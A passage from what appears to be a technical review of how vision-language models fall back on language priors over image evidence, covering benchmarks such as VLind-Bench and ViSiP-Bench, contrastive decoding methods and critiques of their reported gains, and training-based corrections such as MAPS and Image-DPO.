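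They tested eleven models. The table gives percentage accuracy, as judged by another language model, on the original questions and two of the four new kinds.

| Model | Original | Multi-Signal | Vision-Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 58.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 43.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 54.8 | 38.4 |
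| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 36.1 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 29.1 | 10.0 |

Every model does worst on Vision-Grounded questions. Singla and colleagues describe a gap on these questions between open models at 10–16% and proprietary ones at 27–38%, but the small open model Qwen3.5-9B has the highest score.

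They interpret the falling accuracy as a sign that models rely on text, but the new questions are also harder, and even a model that used the image fully could lose accuracy on them. Another language model rated the difficulty of the Vision-Grounded questions at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the Vision-Grounded reference answers.

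Without images, the six smaller open models scored 1–9%, and even on the original questions they reached only 5–9%. This shows that the questions need the image, but not that the models answer from priors when they have it, because a wrong answer can also come from poor vision or reasoning. To separate these causes, a test has to record which wrong answer a model gives or check its vision separately.

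### Images that contradict common knowledge

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a sequence of four tests. For an image of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, the first three check whether a model can identify a torch as what the statue normally holds, recognise the statue in the altered image, and answer according to a written description of the sword despite common knowledge. The fourth tests the language prior by asking about the sword from the image alone, and its result counts only if the model passes the first three. In each test the model must judge one true and one false statement correctly, so random answers succeed 25% of the time.

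GPT-4o, released in May 2024, passed the final test in 89.8% of eligible cases. GPT-4V passed in 77.6%, LLaVA-1.5 13B in 42.0% and InstructBLIP 7B in 14.6%. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP had raw accuracies of 20.9% and 21.0% on the altered images, so without the preliminary tests they would have seemed equally dependent on priors.

For *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 questions and generated three images for each. The usual answer is right for one image and wrong for the other two. A misleading fact before each question strengthens the prior. GPT-4o scored 66.17%, and people scored about 98%. Including an image with the usual answer is useful because a model can't get everything right by always avoiding that answer.

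The largest failures appeared in counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in images of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025. The models answered every control question about unaltered images correctly, but averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, and 2.12% when counting animals' legs. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later that year, did similarly badly.

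Overall, 75.70% of the answers matched the usual count, so roughly nine in ten errors were the answer that the prior predicts. If the models had been unable to count, their mistakes would have varied more. A simple classifier trained on the output of VLMs' image encoders also reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so the information was present before the language model produced an answer. The images were not trivial, though, since people under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96%.

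These errors involve more than a language prior in the strict sense. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so the model must recognise a chicken in the image before it can answer "2". The errors resemble the shortcuts in VQA-CE that combine words with objects. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of usual answers fell to 35.12%, so much of the bias depended on visual context.

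### Each model's own prior

These tests assume that all models expect the same answer. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing is Believing* that the priors of different models agreed less than 80% of the time. In their ViSiP-Bench, each model therefore answers every question twice, first without the image and then with it. The benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice items about unusual but possible scenes. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114, and the question is what he wrote.

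Let $a_B$ be the model's answer without the image, $a_V$ its answer with the image and $a^*$ the correct answer. The prior adherence rate is

$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{\text{number of items with } a_V = a_B \neq a^*}{\text{number of items with } a_B \neq a^*}.$$

The figures here and each model's accuracy exclude items that the model answers correctly without the image. The next table covers 11 of the 24 models. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of errors in which the model repeated its no-image answer. All values are percentages.

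| Model | PAR | Accuracy | Errors that repeat the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72.11 | 21.45 | 92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 59.54 | 32.00 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 63.18 | 28.84 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.03 | 54.86 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 55.61 | 34.17 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.28 | 54.94 | 87 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 51.51 | 42.94 | 90 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 30.04 | 63.01 | 81 |
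| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.44 | 65.87 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.64 | 68.00 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.01 | 69.94 | 87 |

If a model chose evenly among the three wrong options, about a third of its errors would repeat the prior. The actual share is above 80% for all 24 models. Some wrong options may be less plausible than others, but the gap is so large that the prior is the most likely cause of most errors. Better models make fewer errors, but the share that repeats the prior hardly changes.

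The paper's abstract states that prior adherence does not improve with scale, but its overall results show improvement in every model family, apart from a very small rise in InternVL3 from 36.80% at 38 billion parameters to 36.95% at 78 billion. The statement fits some categories better. Larger models also had no fewer questions on which the image barely changed their confidence in the correct answer. In other studies, Lee and colleagues found less reliance on priors in larger models, whereas Vo and colleagues found more in the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. The effect of size probably depends on the task, since counting altered objects requires attention to small details that very familiar scenes can obscure.

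GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are the newest proprietary models in these comparisons, and stronger ones have appeared since. The problem clearly still existed in 2026, but the scores can't be applied to the latest models.

ViSiP-Bench also shares a weakness with VQA-CP. The prior answer is wrong on every scored item, so a model that never repeated its no-image answer would have a PAR of zero, and its accuracy could only stay the same or rise. A correction method can therefore score better here by suppressing the prior answer, without improving the model's vision.

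### Contrastive decoding

CF-VQA subtracts the effect of the question at test time. Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to VLMs and needs no additional training or separate question-only branch. The model computes its next-token logits twice, once with the real image $v$ and once with a version $v'$ that should make it rely more on its prior. For a question $q$ and a candidate token $y$, the new score is

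$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v', q),$$

where $z$ is the logit and $\alpha$ sets the strength, commonly 1. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) makes $v'$ by adding noise to the image. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) leaves the image alone and adds a misleading instruction. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive little attention.

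Suppose that a photograph shows a green banana, and that "yellow" and "green" are the only candidates. These invented logits show the effect at $\alpha = 1$:

| | "Yellow" | "Green" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the photograph | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| With the noisy version | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Contrastive score | 1.5 | 3.1 | −1.6 |

The model would have answered "yellow" by a narrow margin. Contrastive decoding raises the probability of "green" from 0.45 to 0.83.

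In the ideal case, the distorted image leaves only the prior $b$, and the real image adds visual evidence $e$. The score is then

$$(1+\alpha)(b+e) - \alpha b = b + (1+\alpha)\,e.$$

Ideal contrastive decoding keeps the prior and gives more weight to the evidence, $e$. If the photograph is uninformative, $e$ is zero and the answer remains "yellow". The method therefore can't produce the prior inversion seen on VQA-CP.

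But a distorted image can itself favour one answer. If the question is "Is there a chair in the image?", a noisy picture with no visible chair is evidence for "no". Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −0.5 with the real image and −3 with the noisy one. The new log-odds are $2 \times (-0.5) + 3 = 2$, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not there is a chair.

### Gains from answering "yes" more often

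Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They studied POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in an image. Half the correct answers are "yes". In the adversarial version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the image. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| Method | Accuracy, COCO random | Accuracy, GQA adversarial | "Yes" answers, COCO random | "Yes" answers, GQA adversarial |
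|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.1 | 80.9 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 78.0 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| SID | 87.9 | 79.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 |
| Noisy image only | 76.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 41.3 |

Given only the noisy image, the model answers "no" much more often, so subtracting those logits pushes it towards "yes". This helps on the COCO questions, where it had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurts on the adversarial GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often.

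Yin and colleagues then tried to reproduce the gain with two crude controls that do not help the model recognise objects. Adding a request to answer "yes" if possible gave 87.6% on the same COCO questions. Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close gave 89.6%, a point more than VCD.

Contrastive decoding usually also applies a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose probability with the real image is below $\beta$ times that of the most probable token. $\beta$ is often 0.1. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off is 9.12%, so only "no" remains. Without the constraint, random sampling would have answered "yes" 8.8% of the time. With it, sampling always answers "no", as greedy decoding would.

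Many papers compared contrastive decoding with plain sampling, and so credited it with the constraint's effect. On adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.4% with VCD and 76.3% with the constraint alone. On random GQA questions, the constraint explained only part of the gain: the model scored 83.8% with plain sampling, 86.6% with VCD and 85.4% with the constraint alone.

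Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how far each method shifted the log-odds of "yes" on all POPE questions about COCO images to which LLaVA-1.5 7B had answered "yes". VCD added 3.32 on average when the object was absent and 3.60 when it was present. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". Adding one constant to the log-odds for every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. That constant was the best found in a search on the same questions, so it serves as a control, not a recommended method.

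SID's shift did contain some information about the image, averaging 3.11 for correct "yes" answers and 1.61 for wrong ones. Bendre and colleagues point out that the shift still moved both kinds of answer towards "yes", so it couldn't correct the wrong ones. They also stress that correctness explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift, but this figure is naturally low when only about 7% of the "yes" answers are wrong.

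The findings also hold for free text. LLaVA-1.5 7B mentioned an object that was not in the image in 57.4% of captions with sampling, 57.2% with VCD and 50.0% with greedy decoding. The rate was 51.4% when random noise of a similar size replaced VCD's correction. Greedy decoding was also better than every contrastive method tested on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B.

### How this compares with the critique of VQA-CP

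Yin and colleagues used much the same strategy as Teney, Kafle and colleagues had in 2020. Both showed that controls that use the image no better can match a method's gains, and that these gains depend on the balance of answers in the test. Lower accuracy on the adversarial GQA questions serves the same purpose as held-out training questions did for VQA-CP.

VQA-CP rewards inverting the language prior, whereas POPE has balanced answers, and contrastive decoding partly corrects a model's own tendency to answer "no". This correction does improve accuracy on similar questions, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises objects better.

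Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucinations. Their experiments don't fully support this, since they mainly concern yes/no questions and older models. Contrastive decoding does better on ViSiP-Bench, where VCD raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B from 51.29% to 55.48% and lowered its PAR from 42.67% to 39.15%. The items have four options, so a general shift towards "yes" can't explain the improvement. But any push against the prior can raise scores on this benchmark, and the comparison has no control that pushes against the prior without using the image. The gain may therefore come from better use of the image, but these results don't establish that.

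### Training against the prior

Ma and colleagues also compared VCD with other corrections on the same model. "Post-hoc" penalises answers that are likely when the image is empty, which makes it the closest to RUBi and LMH. NaPO trains the model to prefer answers based on the image to those based on the prior. Their own method, MAPS, finds a model's most confident priors and fine-tunes the model on sentences about real exceptions. "Correct without image" counts the ViSiP-Bench items that the model answers correctly from the text alone. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions with images.

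| Method | PAR | Accuracy | Correct without image | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67 | 51.29 | 147 | 55.90 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.71 | 43.11 | 147 | – |
| VCD | 39.15 | 55.48 | 147 | – |
| Post-hoc | 32.05 | 61.94 | 385 | 41.88 |
| NaPO | 37.09 | 57.34 | 209 | 49.51 |
| MAPS | 35.09 | 59.01 | 154 | 56.84 |

Post-hoc has the best scores on ViSiP-Bench but loses 14 points on MMMU-Pro, a trade-off much like LMH's between VQA-CP and VQA v2. Without the image, it answers 385 questions correctly, up from 147, which suggests that the method has made unusual answers more likely whatever the image shows.

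MAPS avoids both effects. The model still gives the usual answer when it has no image, so its gain is unlikely to come from a general preference for rare answers. Its scores on three other general tests changed by less than two points. However, the same language model, Claude Opus 4.7, proposed the benchmark's scenes and wrote the training sentences. Ma and colleagues kept the two sets of text separate, but similar ideas could still occur in both.

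Image-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, is closer to CSS. It keeps the question and answer fixed and pairs an intact image $I_w$ with a blurred, pixelated or edited one, $I_l$. For either image $I$, let $r(I)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, divided by the probability from an earlier copy of the model. With $\alpha$ as a scaling factor, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,r(I_w) - r(I_l)\,]\big).$$ CSS trains on each altered example separately, whereas this loss compares the two images directly. If both copies of the model ignored the image, the two ratios would be equal and the loss would stay at 0.69, however common or rare the answer became. Merely inverting the prior would then gain nothing. Luo and colleagues report improvements for LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian, two open models.

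Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers. On 100 held-out images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points, depending on the kind of question. On 200 questions from other sources, the best version improved from 40.9% to 58.4%. The second result is more convincing because the first may partly reflect better formatting. Neither result shows how much of the gain comes from weaker language priors, since the reward favours any improvement in answering.

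*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concerns a different kind of prior, an outdated hint in the prompt about where something is on a screen. Editing the internal states of four VLMs restored the correct answer in 60 of 66 cases. The edit requires a second run without the misleading hint, so it is a way to study the error but not yet a practical correction.

### RUBi, LMH and CSS on pretrained models

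The mitigation results above are for newer methods, so they are not direct evidence about RUBi, LMH or CSS on VLMs that generate their answers. The nearest evidence is for LXMERT, which is pretrained but chooses its answers from a fixed list. In the 2020 tests by Clark and colleagues, LMH raised LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it on in-domain questions, so both effects persisted despite pretraining.

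LMH would be the easiest of the three to adapt. The token probabilities a VLM gives without the image could replace the bias-only model, and training could combine them with the probabilities it gives with the image. But LMH was designed to keep a model from learning a prior, whereas a VLM already has one, and fine-tuning might weaken that prior only for questions like those in the tuning data. RUBi would need a mask over tens of thousands of tokens at every step instead of one over 3,000 complete answers. CSS has a more basic problem, because a VLM's token probabilities always add up to one and so can't match its all-zero labels. It would need another target, such as a sentence stating that the image doesn't show the answer.
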